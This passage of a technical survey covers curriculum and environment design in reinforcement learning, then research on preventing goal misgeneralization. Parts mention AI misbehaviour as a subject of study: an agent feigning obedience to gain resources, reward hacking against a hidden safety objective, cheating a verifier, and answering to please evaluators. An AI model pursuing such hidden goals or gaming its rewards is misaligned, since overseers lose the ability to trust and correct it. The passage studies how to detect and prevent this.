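The constant $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how quickly the weight on later errors decreases. The agent always fails on a level far beyond its ability and learns to predict failure, so the error is small. The errors should be largest on levels the agent has just begun to solve.

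The researchers tested this on 16 video games, with 200 training levels per game. The average return on unseen levels was 28% higher than with uniform sampling, and the improvement was statistically significant in 10 of the games. In one set of mazes with obstacles, an agent that replayed levels from a pool of 6,000 did better than one that sampled uniformly from all of the roughly 4 billion levels. The replayed mazes became harder during training, although the algorithm had no information about difficulty. The algorithm took about 4,000 updates to find a useful progression.

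The same rule for choosing levels is still in use, for example in *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) and *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026).

### Training only on replayed levels

In the original method the agent also learns from new random levels, which weakens any guarantee about its worst case. Suppose a share $q$ of attempts are on levels that maximize regret, the rest are on random levels, and returns lie between $B^-$ and $B^+$. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* shows that, at equilibrium, the agent's largest regret may exceed the minimum possible by up to

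$$2\,(B^+ - B^-)(1 - q)$$

If half the attempts are replays, this equals the whole range of returns, so the bound provides no guarantee. The excess arises because an agent can raise its average return on random levels by giving up performance on unusual ones.

Robust prioritized level replay removes this incentive. The agent still plays new random levels so the algorithm can score them, but learns only from replayed levels. In theory, this restores the minimax regret guarantee at equilibrium, as long as the score measures true regret.

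Learning from fewer attempts also worked better in practice. Across eight kinds of test maze, the mean return after 250 million steps was 0.6 for the robust version, 0.5 for the original, 0.4 for domain randomization and 0.2 for PAIRED. The robust version reached 0.7 after 500 million steps, by which point it had made as many policy updates as the original had in 250 million. It also beat the original in the car-racing game with half as many updates.

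These experiments also cast some doubt on PAIRED's first results. Dennis and colleagues had allowed PAIRED's designer up to 50 walls but given their randomization baseline only 25. When both had 50, randomization did better. Using PAIRED's designer to propose levels for a store improved on PAIRED alone, but in the racing game the combination still did worse than randomization.

### Editing stored levels

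Replay can only choose among levels that the generator happens to produce. A maze with a long winding corridor may never turn up, even if the store already holds one that is nearly right. Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, addressed this with ACCEL, which adds editing to the robust version of replay:

1. The agent trains on a level from the store.
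2. The algorithm makes a handful of random edits to that level, such as adding or removing walls or moving the goal.
3. The agent plays the edited level without learning from it.
4. The edited level enters the store if its score is high enough.

ACCEL assumes that a small edit usually causes only a small change in regret, so slightly edited versions of a useful level are likely to be useful too. Even so, edits can change what the agent has to do. In one example, three mazes derived from the same maze looked similar from the starting square, but each required a different route. The mazes began as empty rooms and became complex through repeated editing.

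The researchers tested the trained agents on mazes of 51 by 51 squares, far larger than any in training. ACCEL's agents solved 53% of them, compared with 25% for robust replay, and the other methods failed. Successful agents roughly followed the left-hand wall, which is a general strategy for mazes of this type.

The difference was larger for a simulated two-legged walker on terrain with eight adjustable features. ACCEL's agents reached almost 75% of the best possible performance, nearly three times the figure for replay. Parker-Holder and colleagues suggest that the other agents may have settled into a local optimum. An agent lost 100 points for falling, so on terrain that was too hard it could do reasonably well by standing still. In an ablation, starting from easy terrain mattered more for the walker than in mazes, which is consistent with this explanation. ACCEL's agents were still weak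 on the hardest terrain. In a version with five adjustable features, they solved 12% of levels that combined high obstacles, wide gaps and rough ground, compared with 1% for replay.

Training cannot always start from simple levels. An empty room is easy to navigate, but in hide-and-seek it leaves the agent nowhere to hide.

### What the scores measure

Robust replay and ACCEL rely on estimates of regret. One is positive value loss, which changes Jiang and colleagues' score by counting only cases where the agent did better than it predicted:

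$$\text{PVL} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\max\Big(\sum_{k=t}^{T}(\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}\delta_k,\; 0\Big)$$

Another, called maximum Monte Carlo or MaxMC, uses the best return the agent has ever achieved on the level, $R_{\max}$, in place of the best possible one:

$$\text{MaxMC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\big(R_{\max} - V(s_t)\big)$$

Learnability does not try to estimate regret. If $p$ is the share of attempts in which the agent solves the level,

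$$\text{learnability} = p(1-p)$$

A level the agent solves half the time gets the maximum score, $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. At a success rate of 0.95, the score is $0.95 \times 0.05 = 0.0475$, about a fifth as much, and at 1 it is zero. The first factor is the chance that an attempt produces a success to learn from, and the second is the room left for improvement. Their product is also the variance of a success-or-failure outcome.

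All three scores look sensible in theory. In a simple case, a level gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, there is no discounting, $\lambda = 1$, and the agent correctly predicts a return of $p$ until the attempt ends. Positive value loss is then $1-p$ on a success and 0 on a failure, so it averages $p(1-p)$, which equals the learnability. If the agent has solved the level at least once, MaxMC is $1-p$, which is the agent's regret if a perfect policy would always solve the level.

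Both results depend on the agent predicting its return accurately. If the agent always solves a level but predicts a return of 0.6, positive value loss and MaxMC are both 0.4. Positive value loss ranks this mastered level above every level whose return the agent predicts correctly, because those score at most 0.25 on average.

### Testing the estimates

*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman et al., 2024) tested whether this happens in practice. It introduced JaxNav, a simulator in which a wheeled robot finds its way to a goal using laser distance readings. The robot sees little of the map at any time, which makes the return hard to predict.

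The researchers took the best agent from their runs of replay with MaxMC and had it play random levels. They selected 2,500 of these levels, spread evenly over ten bands of success rate from 0 to 1. The agent then played each level again in ten parallel copies of the simulator, and they compared the average scores with success rate and learnability.

MaxMC did not correlate with learnability and had a slight positive correlation with success rate. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but was so noisy that mastered levels often ranked alongside useful ones. Jiang and colleagues' original score follows the same approach, and the researchers examined it separately in an appendix.

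Rutherford and colleagues did not calculate the regret of each of the 2,500 levels, so this evidence is indirect. It is still quite strong, because a perfect policy succeeds on every solvable level, so regret should fall as the agent's success rate rises. A score that rises with success rate, even slightly, moves in the opposite direction. They think the main cause is poor value prediction when the agent sees so little of its surroundings.

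They also examined the levels in each method's store, averaging over all of training. The last row is for their own method, described below.

| Method and score | Mean learnability | Mean success rate | Median success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay, positive value loss | 0.01 | 85% | 96% |
| Replay, MaxMC | 0.02 | 84% | 98% |
| ACCEL, positive value loss | 0.01 | 94% | 95% |
| ACCEL, MaxMC | 0.01 | 97% | 100% |
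| Sampling for learnability | 0.22 | 59% | 61% |

Most of the replayed experience therefore came from levels that the agent had already mastered. Even the 50 highest-scoring levels in a store had very low learnability. The random levels from which the new method selected had a mean learnability of 0.01, so by this measure the older methods' stores were hardly more useful than an unsorted sample.

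### Sampling by learnability

Rutherford and colleagues' alternative, Sampling For Learnability, directly measures the agent's success rate $p$ on each level. At regular intervals, the algorithm draws a batch of random levels, typically 5,000, and the agent plays them without learning. The algorithm keeps the levels with the highest $p(1-p)$, typically 1,000. Until the next batch, the agent trains on a mixture of these and new random levels, half of each by default.

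The researchers compared methods by measuring how often agents succeeded on their own worst levels. Each agent made ten attempts at each of 10,000 random solvable levels. The researchers then retested it on the few percent where it had done worst, so that bad luck in the first attempts would not distort the result.

With a single robot in JaxNav, all methods had similar average success, but agents trained on levels selected by learnability did better on their worst levels. With four robots, learnability beat every other method on both random and hand-designed maps. In the standard maze environment, most methods tied on hand-designed tests, and learnability again did better on the worst levels. It also beat replay and randomization in XLand-Minigrid, where the rules and goals vary between tasks.

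Further experiments suggest that the improvement comes from the score. Replay and ACCEL did better with learnability than with MaxMC. The researchers also tested a version that scored levels by $1-p$ and drew only from solvable levels, which approximates exact regret closely. It matched learnability in single-robot JaxNav, so regret seems to be a good criterion when it can be computed. When the researchers drew from all levels, the same score did poorly because it favoured impossible ones.

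The shape of the learnability curve matters less. Giving every partly solved level the same score still beat replay and ACCEL in JaxNav, and replay in XLand-Minigrid, though by a smaller margin. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from leaving out levels that the agent always or never solves. Moving the curve's peak from a success rate of 0.5 to 0.6 worked slightly better in JaxNav, but moving it to 0.99 worked badly.

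The extra attempts added little time because the simulator ran thousands of levels in parallel on a graphics processor. A JaxNav run took 46 minutes, compared with 42 for ordinary replay and 84 for the robust version. In a slow simulator, playing 5,000 levels just to choose among them could take far longer than the training.

Learnability applies most clearly where each attempt either succeeds or fails and the level behaves the same way every time. For tasks with graded rewards, Rutherford and colleagues suggest using the variance of the return across attempts, but they did not test this. Variance could also mislead if the environment is random, because outcomes may vary for reasons the agent cannot control.

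Learnability can also miss levels that would correct a degenerate strategy. If an agent pursues the wrong goal and always fails the few levels that would reveal the mistake, those levels score zero, the same as impossible ones. A level where the agent has learned to cheat the verifier looks mastered and also scores zero. Rare successes are easy to miss too, because an agent that solves a level 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing ten attempts in a row.

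### Looking for attempts that go wrong

Mead and colleagues returned to estimating regret in January 2026, with a score called Maximised Negative Advantage. Positive value loss is high when an attempt goes better than expected, but they argue that a difficult level is more likely to produce an attempt that seems promising and then goes wrong.

The score compares the best prospect that the agent saw during an attempt with what followed. Over the next $n$ steps from state $s_t$, the best prospect is

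$$V_n^{\max}(s_t) = \max_{0 \le m \le n}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{m-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k} + \gamma^m V(s_{t+m})\Big]$$

Each term adds the reward collected over $m$ steps to the return predicted from there. The $n$-step estimate subtracts the last of these terms, which is the agent's position after all $n$ steps:

$$G_t^{(n)} = V_n^{\max}(s_t) - \Big[\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k} + \gamma^n V(s_{t+n})\Big]$$

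If the predicted return rises to 0.8 when the agent nears the goal and then falls to 0.1 when it finds the way blocked, the estimate is about 0.7. If the prospects improve at every step, it is zero. The final score averages over different values of $n$ and over all steps of the attempt:

$$\text{MNA} = C \cdot \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\Big[(1-\lambda)\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}\lambda^n G_t^{(n)}\Big]$$

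The factor $C$ is 0 if the agent has never solved the level and 1 otherwise. Without it, an impossible level could score highly because the agent wrongly expected to succeed. The gap between the best prospect and the prediction at the start is a lower bound on regret if the environment is deterministic and the predictions are exact, but it is only an estimate when the predictions are learned.

Mead and colleagues tried the score with replay, with ACCEL and with their dynamic designer, which builds levels as the agent explores them. Its reward for each building decision is the part of the score that accumulates before the next one:

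$$r_g = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=\tau(g)}^{\tau(g+1)-1} G_t$$

Here $\tau(g)$ is the agent's time step at building decision $g$, and $G_t$ is the score at step $t$. The table gives average success over eight runs on hand-designed test levels, after training on 13 by 13 mazes or on 9 by 9 levels of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes into place.

| Method | Score | Plain mazes | Mazes needing a key | Sokoban |
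|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | none | 76% | 52% | 0% |
| Sampling for learnability | $p(1-p)$ | 88% | 68% | 2% |
| Replay | Positive value loss | 75% | 3% | 13% |
| Replay | MaxMC | 83% | 29% | 36% |
| Replay | MNA | 92% | 84% | 36% |
| ACCEL | Positive value loss | 87% | 45% | 16% |
| ACCEL | MaxMC | 86% | 72% | 51% |
| ACCEL | MNA | 91% | 90% | 21% |
| Dynamic designer | MNA | 96% | 93% | 49% |

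The key mazes show that a poor score can harm training. Few random mazes require the key, and replay with positive value loss left agents far worse at using it than agents trained with no selection. Learnability did better but still fell well short of the new score. Mead and colleagues suggest that learnability fell short because it uses only the final outcome of an attempt, whereas their score uses the whole attempt.

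The choice of score matters even more for a designer that learns to build levels than for replay. The dynamic designer did no better than domain randomization, and usually worse, when trained on positive value loss or MaxMC. Replay only picks the best-scoring levels from a random sample, but a trained designer actively searches for levels that exploit the score's errors.

In key mazes, the dynamic designer's advantage over replay using the same score was large only at the biggest size. The designer reached 78% to replay's 77% after training on 17 by 17 mazes, and 80% to 43% on 21 by 21 mazes.

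In Sokoban, ACCEL did much better with MaxMC than with the new score, possibly because most random Sokoban levels are impossible and many of the rest are already hard, so there is less need for a score that favors difficult levels. ACCEL can also change the difficulty gradually by adding or removing one box at a time. The dynamic designer is further limited because it needs information about which parts of a level the agent is about to see. This is simple to get in a grid but much harder in a 3D game or a robot simulator.

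### Varying the task along with the level

All of these methods assume either a fixed task or a ready-made list of tasks. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues, November 2025) extended replay and editing to pairs of a task and a level. Its system, ATLAS, represents each task as a reward machine, a small diagram of stages that the agent must pass through. The instruction "go to a ball, then go to a red square" has three stages: the start, the point after reaching the ball, and completion, which gives a reward of 1.

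Randomly pairing tasks with levels rarely produces a solvable problem, because a task may require a red door in a level that has none. When Furelos-Blanco and colleagues drew tasks and levels independently, only 2.7% of pairs were solvable, and agents trained on random pairs learned almost nothing. Agents trained with robust replay or ACCEL did far better on both random problems and a set of 150 hand-designed ones. The share of solvable pairs in these methods' stores rose to nearly 100%.

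The researchers then restricted each task to objects present in its level, which raised the share of solvable pairs to 83.4%. Random sampling now matched the other methods, at about 92% on the hand-designed problems. Replay and ACCEL improved by only 1 to 3%, since they had already been filtering out the impossible pairs. This may help explain why the same family of methods helped so little in JaxNav, where the agent could solve most random levels. Regret estimates can help avoid impossible levels even when they don't reliably separate mastered levels from partly learned ones.

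ATLAS can edit the level, the task or both, for instance by adding a room or a stage. It can also turn a partly completed attempt into a new problem, either by treating the stage the agent reached as the goal or by starting from there. Switching off either level edits or task edits made the agents significantly worse. ATLAS usually makes 7 to 10 edits at a time. Making only one reduced performance by about 40%, while making 20 changed it by only about 2%. Useful levels did not have to be close copies of earlier ones, at least for these problems.

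## Preventing an agent from learning the wrong goal

A mouse in a simulated maze earns a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese. In nearly every training maze, the cheese is in the top-left corner, so a mouse that learns to go to the corner earns about as much as one that learns to go to the cheese. When the cheese is somewhere else, the corner-seeking mouse still navigates the maze well, but it goes to the corner instead of the cheese.

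This is goal misgeneralization, the same failure as in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues, who trained an earlier version of this mouse, distinguish it from a capability failure, in which an agent in unfamiliar surroundings stops doing anything sensible. They think a wrong goal may be more dangerous, because a skilled agent can steer itself into arbitrarily bad situations, while an incompetent one mostly causes accidents. The stand-in for the intended goal can also be a feature such as colour. In another of their experiments, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. Its training had not established whether colour or shape mattered, and they report that it chose the gem 89% of the time. The problem also occurs outside reinforcement learning. A blog post, *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, mentions a language model, Gopher,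 that asked redundant questions after seeing a few examples of a task.

The idea of shaping an agent's goals through its training environment predates these experiments. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, begins with a plan to train an agent in an environment that rewards honesty, cooperation and corrigibility (accepting or even helping with human corrections), perhaps with direct rewards for following human instructions. People would then inspect the finished model with transparency tools, which are meant to reveal what a network is computing. Hubinger points out that the agent might follow instructions only to gain resources. During training, that agent could look exactly like an obedient one. A natural remedy is to give instructions that often conflict with whatever else the agent might want, so that obedience and self-interest no longer earn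 the same reward.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied whether a designer can find such situations automatically, without anyone knowing in advance what the wrong goal will be.

### Levels that tell two goals apart

Let $U^\theta(\pi)$ be the return of policy $\pi$ on level $\theta$ under the intended goal, and $\tilde U^\theta(\pi)$ its return under the wrong one. The non-distinguishing levels described earlier are those where

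$$\arg\max_\pi \tilde U^\theta(\pi) \subseteq \arg\max_\pi U^\theta(\pi)$$

When the cheese is in the corner, the shortest path to the corner is also the shortest path to the cheese, so the level is non-distinguishing. Any level where walls cut the mouse off from the cheese is also non-distinguishing, because every policy gets zero reward under the intended goal.

A level is $C$-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the wrong goal falls more than $C$ short of the best return under the intended goal:

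$$U^\theta(\pi) < \max_{\pi'} U^\theta(\pi') - C$$

The definition requires only one such policy because several policies can be optimal for the wrong goal. If the corner gives reward only once, a mouse can visit it and then either stay there or go on to the cheese. Both policies are optimal for the corner goal, but a mouse that stays misses the cheese. For $C$ above zero, some levels fit neither definition because pursuing the wrong goal there loses some reward on the intended goal, but at most $C$.

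### Average return and worst-case regret

Both of the main theorems allow training to stop within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the best result. For average return, suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, a share $\alpha$ of training levels are $C$-distinguishing, and the rest are non-distinguishing. After training, the agent faces a new mixture in which the share is $\beta$, which is larger. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, there is a policy that

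- comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return in training,
- is optimal for the wrong goal on the new mixture, and
- falls more than $\beta C$ short of the best return there under the intended goal.

The earlier averaging argument covers the first point. For the other two, the proof builds the policy level by level. On every level it chooses behaviour that serves the wrong goal perfectly, and on each distinguishing level this behaviour also loses more than $C$. A single policy can combine these choices because the agent can see which level it is in.

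Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training mazes, and training stops once the average return is within 0.02 of the best possible. With the experiments' discount factor of 0.999, a mouse that starts 20 steps from the cheese can earn $0.999^{19} \approx 0.98$. A mouse that always goes to the corner and stays there loses this 0.98 in 1% of mazes, or 0.0098 on average. That is about half the tolerance, so training can stop with this policy. If the cheese is later always away from the corner, the mouse earns almost nothing.

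If a designer trains the mouse only on distinguishing mazes, the average loss rises to 0.98, which is 49 times the tolerance of 0.02. Far fewer of these mazes are enough to rule out this policy, because its loss exceeds the tolerance once they make up more than about 2% of training. But at that share, a mouse that misses the cheese in only a tenth of possible positions would still pass. To correct that mouse, the designer has to concentrate on the mazes where it fails, as a designer that maximizes regret does.

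The second theorem covers this designer. Suppose a policy's largest regret on any level is within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest that any policy can achieve. Then for every mixture $D$ of levels,

$$U^D(\pi) \ge \max_{\pi'} U^D(\pi') - \varepsilon$$

The guarantee holds because the agent sees the level. Some policy is therefore optimal on every level, which makes the smallest possible worst-case regret zero, and the trained policy's worst-case regret is at most $\varepsilon$. Its average regret on any mixture of levels cannot exceed its worst-case regret, so it too is at most $\varepsilon$. If the designer only comes within $\delta$ of the highest regret, the bound becomes $\varepsilon + \delta$.

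This argument doesn't depend on what the wrong goal is, so nobody has to identify it beforehand. The guarantee covers any wrong goal, as long as the designer can choose the levels that expose it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best return on every mixture must be an approximate minimax regret policy. Another training method could therefore succeed on every mixture only by finding such a policy.

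The guarantee weakens when the agent cannot see the whole level, because unavoidable regret on some levels may stop it from learning on others. The bound then becomes $\varepsilon + g$, where $g$ is the unavoidable regret in the worst case minus the unavoidable regret on the mixture of levels the agent faces.

### Three grid worlds

The experiments used 13-by-13 mazes that were fully visible to the agent, so they don't test the partially observed case. In the third world, the mouse needs a key to open each chest, and only chests earn a reward. Keys are scarce in most training levels, so collecting them is a good habit there, but it wastes time when keys are plentiful.

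| | Cheese in the corner | Cheese on a dish | Keys and chests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong goal | Reach the top-left corner | Reach the dish | Collect keys for their own sake |
| Usual training level | Cheese in the corner | Cheese on the dish | 3 keys, 10 chests |
| Distinguishing level | Cheese placed at random | Cheese and dish placed separately | 10 keys, 3 chests |
| Share that domain randomization needed | About 10% | About 1% | About 10% |

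The classification is approximate. For example, a randomly placed piece of cheese may be out of reach or land in the corner, and the keys may be arranged so that collecting them all takes only a small detour.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. They compared domain randomization with two designers, robust level replay and ACCEL, and ran each designer with two measures of regret. The first estimated regret as the agent's best return so far on the level minus its current average. The second used the true best return, which a program computed by solving each level. For keys and chests, the program checked 21,600 possible orders of collection per level. The true best return is unavailable for most real tasks, but using it separates the effect of the designer from the effect of a poor estimate.

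In the world with cheese in the corner, randomization failed when 1% of levels were distinguishing, but every designer produced agents that learned the right goal, and some did so with fewer such levels. ACCEL with exact regret was the most reliable, succeeding in all three worlds at every share tested above zero, down to one level in 100,000. At that lowest share, by a rough count from the published settings, the generator would have produced at most a few dozen distinguishing levels in an entire run. The other combinations of designer and regret measure all failed at some point as these levels became rarer, and replay with estimated regret was generally the weakest of them.

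The levels that the designers stored explain much of this. In most cases the designers replayed distinguishing levels far more often than the generator produced them. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits moved walls and starting positions but never separated the cheese from the corner or the dish, so they could make more distinguishing levels only from an existing one.

The failed agents could solve mazes. They earned high returns on ordinary levels, and on levels that distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one, they scored well when measured against the wrong goal. When the researchers tried the cheese in 122 positions in one maze, a few trained agents found it in most positions but consistently missed it in others.

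Part of the designers' advantage might come from extra computation, since they took about 80 minutes per run in the two cheese worlds, compared with 40 for randomization. To check whether randomization would do as well with more training, the researchers extended it in the dish world from 200 million steps to 1.5 billion. When 0.1% of levels were distinguishing, the agents gradually stopped pursuing the dish. The first theorem would suggest this result, because longer training should reduce $\varepsilon$. When distinguishing levels were rarer, the extra training helped little, and the agents still did worse than those trained with most designers for 200 million steps. This is fairly good evidence that the designers' choice of levels matters, although it comes from three runs per setting in one world.

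The 1% threshold in the dish world depends partly on how the researchers presented the dish. They put six copies of the dish's position in the agent's input and only one of the cheese's, to encourage the agent to learn the wrong goal. With one copy of each, even randomization was fairly robust when corrective examples were a small share of training. Adding copies of the dish's position made randomization much worse but had little effect on the designers. The thresholds are therefore better evidence about these particular mazes than about how many corrective examples a training set needs in general.

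A designer that minimizes return failed here too, because it favored unsolvable mazes, the problem that led to PAIRED. In the corner world, about 80% of the mazes in its store were unsolvable, compared with 18% of the ordinary training mazes, and its agents didn't even learn to reach cheese in the corner.

### When the designer misjudges regret

Keys and chests was the only world where a designer did worse than randomization, which trains the agent on a fixed mixture. ACCEL with estimated regret was less likely than randomization to produce an agent with the right goal there, although ACCEL with exact regret succeeded throughout.

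The estimate is reliable only if the agent has done well on a level at least once. Suppose a level has three chests within reach, but the mouse spends so long gathering keys that it opens only one on every attempt. Its best and average returns are both about 1, so the estimated regret is 0, although the true regret is close to 2. The level therefore looks mastered, even though the designer should replay it. A lucky attempt could reveal the mistake, but with only three chests and ten keys, high returns rarely happen by chance.

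Estimated regret also misled replay, but not as badly as it misled ACCEL. Abdel Sadek and colleagues think ACCEL's flexibility made it do worse. Editing produces more of whatever levels score highly, so if the score favours ordinary levels, the store probably fills with copies of them.

They suggest training a separate network to estimate the best return, as PAIRED does, or using the agent's own value predictions, but neither is an obvious fix. A separate network trained on the same levels could learn the same habit of hoarding keys. The agent's value predictions can also reflect a wrong goal. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that the part of the network that predicts returns had learned to value a location, while the part that chooses actions had learned to move right.

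### Reaching the corrective levels

Both the theory and the designers depend on access to levels that distinguish the goals. When the generator produced no such levels and edits couldn't create them, even ACCEL with exact regret had none to train on. In a further experiment, the researchers let edits place the cheese freely or change whether keys or chests were scarce. ACCEL then filled its store with distinguishing levels and could prevent goal misgeneralization, even though the generator never produced one.

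This is encouraging, but it moves the problem to whoever decides what the designer can edit. The person who made the cheese's position editable didn't have to know that the mouse would learn to seek the corner, only that position might matter. A maze has few features to vary, but a software task or a conversation may have far too many to list, and the one that would expose a wrong goal may be left out.

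The corrective levels also have to differ enough from the usual ones. When Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around one corner, the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran a similar experiment, keeping the cheese near the corner in the distinguishing levels and then testing agents with the cheese anywhere. Agents trained with randomization did poorly whatever the size of the region. The designers found and replayed the unusual levels, but this corrected the goal only in some cases.

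Timing may matter as well. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in small mazes, most of them on one target and then on another. After the second stage, the agents still tended to favour features of their first target. If the two targets shared a feature, the agents valued it more strongly and learned much less about whatever was new in the second target. A mouse that already values the corner might therefore learn little about cheese from further mazes where the two coincide, so a designer has reason to begin early. A late start might still work, however. The second stage never put the old target beside the new one, so the agents had no incentive to give up their old preference. A designer that places the cheese away from the corner would provide one. Brown and Young also trained each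 agent only once, with a single network design.

An agent built on a language model may already have preferences that it didn't learn from the designer's levels. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), such an agent always fetched a key when it needed one to unlock a door, but objects that only looked like goals, such as a useless key, also influenced its behaviour. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. A level with a useless key is easy to build once someone has noticed this behaviour, but until then the designer would have to find such a level by searching for high regret.

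### When the reward is silent or the measure is too coarse

A level that separates the intended goal from a wrong one is useful only if its reward favours the intended goal. If it doesn't, optimization can make matters worse. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), reinforcement learning on a flawed reward in text-based grid worlds widened the gap between that reward and a hidden safety objective.

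For some goals, nobody can provide the correct reward. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) describes an AI system that answers questions about the weather. The developers can check its answers about temperature, rain and wind against measurements, but they have no measurements of sunshine. The system could learn to report its own best estimate or to give whatever answer the developers would judge to be true. Both policies earn full reward as long as the developers' judgements are correct in training. The policies differ only where the developers would be wrong, and in those cases the feedback would favour the answer that matches the developers' mistake.

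Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is guaranteed to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. This is compatible with the minimax regret theorem, which assumes a correct reward on distinguishing levels. Their result applies to tasks where that assumption cannot hold, so a better search for levels would not help.

No one seems to have independently replicated the cheese and key experiments so far. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) object to measuring an agent only against the best possible policy, as regret does, and list the minimax regret experiments among the work that does so. For example, the best policy in one level might earn 10 while the agent does nothing and earns 0. In another level, the best policy might be to do nothing and earn 0, while the agent causes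 damage worth −10. Regret is 10 in both levels, so a designer that maximizes it has no reason to prefer the level where the agent does harm.

Marklund and colleagues propose comparing the agent's outcome with what would have happened if nobody had deployed it. They measure harm by how far the outcome falls from that baseline towards the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. The objection is weaker if training achieves a small worst-case regret. An agent that is always within 0.02 of the best policy cannot do much worse than no agent, provided the best policy does at least as well as no agent. The objection matters more for the designers in these experiments, because they left some agents with large regret on some levels, with no indication of whether those failures were harmless.

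## Designers that change rules and payoffs

The designers described so far mostly choose levels and leave the reward function unchanged. A designer can also keep the level fixed and change the reward for each action. This is especially useful when several agents learn together, because each agent may be doing the best it can for itself while the group does badly, and changing the level's layout does not fix that.

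Economists call choosing such rules mechanism design. Much of the work, including *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), uses the two-level structure described earlier, with the designer as leader and the agents as followers.

### Influencing an agent without controlling it

Zhang, Chen and Parkes gave an early formal account of environment design in *A General Approach to Environment Design with One Agent* (2009). In their setting, an "interested party" cannot reprogram an agent but can make limited changes to its surroundings, as a teacher does by handing out gold stars. Zhang and Parkes had introduced the idea in 2008 for a narrower case, in which the party could only add limited rewards.

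The agent has private preferences and abilities $\mu$, and $f(\mu, e)$ is the set of decisions it considers best in environment $e$. The party picks a change $\Delta$ from an allowed set, which turns $e$ into $e_\Delta$. A goal function $G(x, \Delta)$ gives the value to the party of decision $x$, including any cost of the change. If the party knows $\mu$, it solves

$$\max_{\Delta}\; \min_{x \in f(\mu,\, e_\Delta)} G(x, \Delta)$$

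The minimum is needed because the agent may be indifferent between several decisions, and the party cannot assume the agent will pick the one the party prefers.

Usually the party does not know $\mu$ and has to infer it from behaviour. Zhang and colleagues have it choose a candidate $\mu$ that fits everything the agent has done so far, along with a change that would work if the candidate were right. If the agent's response falls short, the party discards that candidate and tries another. With $n$ possible candidates, this process comes within $\kappa$ of the best achievable value in at most

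$$\Big\lceil \log_2 \Big\lceil \tfrac{G_{\max} - G_{\min}}{\kappa} \Big\rceil \Big\rceil + n$$

rounds. For 100 candidates, values between 0 and 1, and $\kappa = 0.01$, that is 107 rounds.

The basic method assumes that the agent's way of deciding is fixed and that the agent ignores how its present choices will affect the designer's later changes. An agent that considered those effects might misbehave to attract a larger incentive. An agent still in training breaks the first assumption, because the same incentive can produce different behaviour as training continues. The designer then has to predict how incentives will change what the agent learns.

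### Predicting the next learning step

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose both get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. A designer then charges a fine $f$ for defecting. One player's payoffs become

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | $5 - f$ | $1 - f$ |

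Without the fine, defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so both players defect and get 1 instead of 3. If the fine $f$ is above 2, cooperating always gives a higher payoff. With a fine of 1.5, cooperating is better only when the other player defects. Each player then does best by doing the opposite of the other, so one of them may settle on defection.

The same threshold appears in the learning gradient. If one player cooperates with probability $p$ and the other with probability $q$, the first player's expected payoff is $1 + 4q - p - pq - f(1-p)$. Its derivative with respect to $p$ is $f - 1 - q$, which is positive for every $q$ only when $f$ is above 2.

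Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018), in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, trained a designer to find such incentives. The designer observes the players' actions, gives them extra rewards or punishments, and tries to maximize welfare $W$, the sum of the players' original payoffs. Ordinary reinforcement learning works poorly here because $W$ does not depend directly on the designer's weights. The incentives affect $W$ only by changing what the players learn, so the designer accounts for their effect on the players' next learning step.

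Let $x_i$ be player $i$'s weights, $\phi$ the planner's weights, $V_i$ the player's expected payoff in the original game, and $B_i$ its expected payoff from the planner's incentives. The player takes a gradient step with learning rate $\eta_i$:

$$\Delta x_i = \eta_i \nabla_{x_i}\big(V_i + B_i\big)$$

For small steps, welfare afterwards is roughly $W + \sum_i (\Delta x_i)^\top \nabla_{x_i} W$. Only $B_i$ depends directly on $\phi$, so the planner's gradient is

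$$\nabla_\phi W(x + \Delta x) \approx \sum_i \eta_i \,\big(\nabla_\phi \nabla_{x_i} B_i\big)^\top \nabla_{x_i} W$$

The factor $\nabla_{x_i} W$ is the effect on welfare of a small change in player $i$'s behaviour. The factor $\nabla_\phi \nabla_{x_i} B_i$ measures how changing the planner's weights would change the way incentives push that player's learning. The planner therefore strengthens incentives that push a player towards behaviour that benefits the group, and strengthens them more for players who learn quickly.

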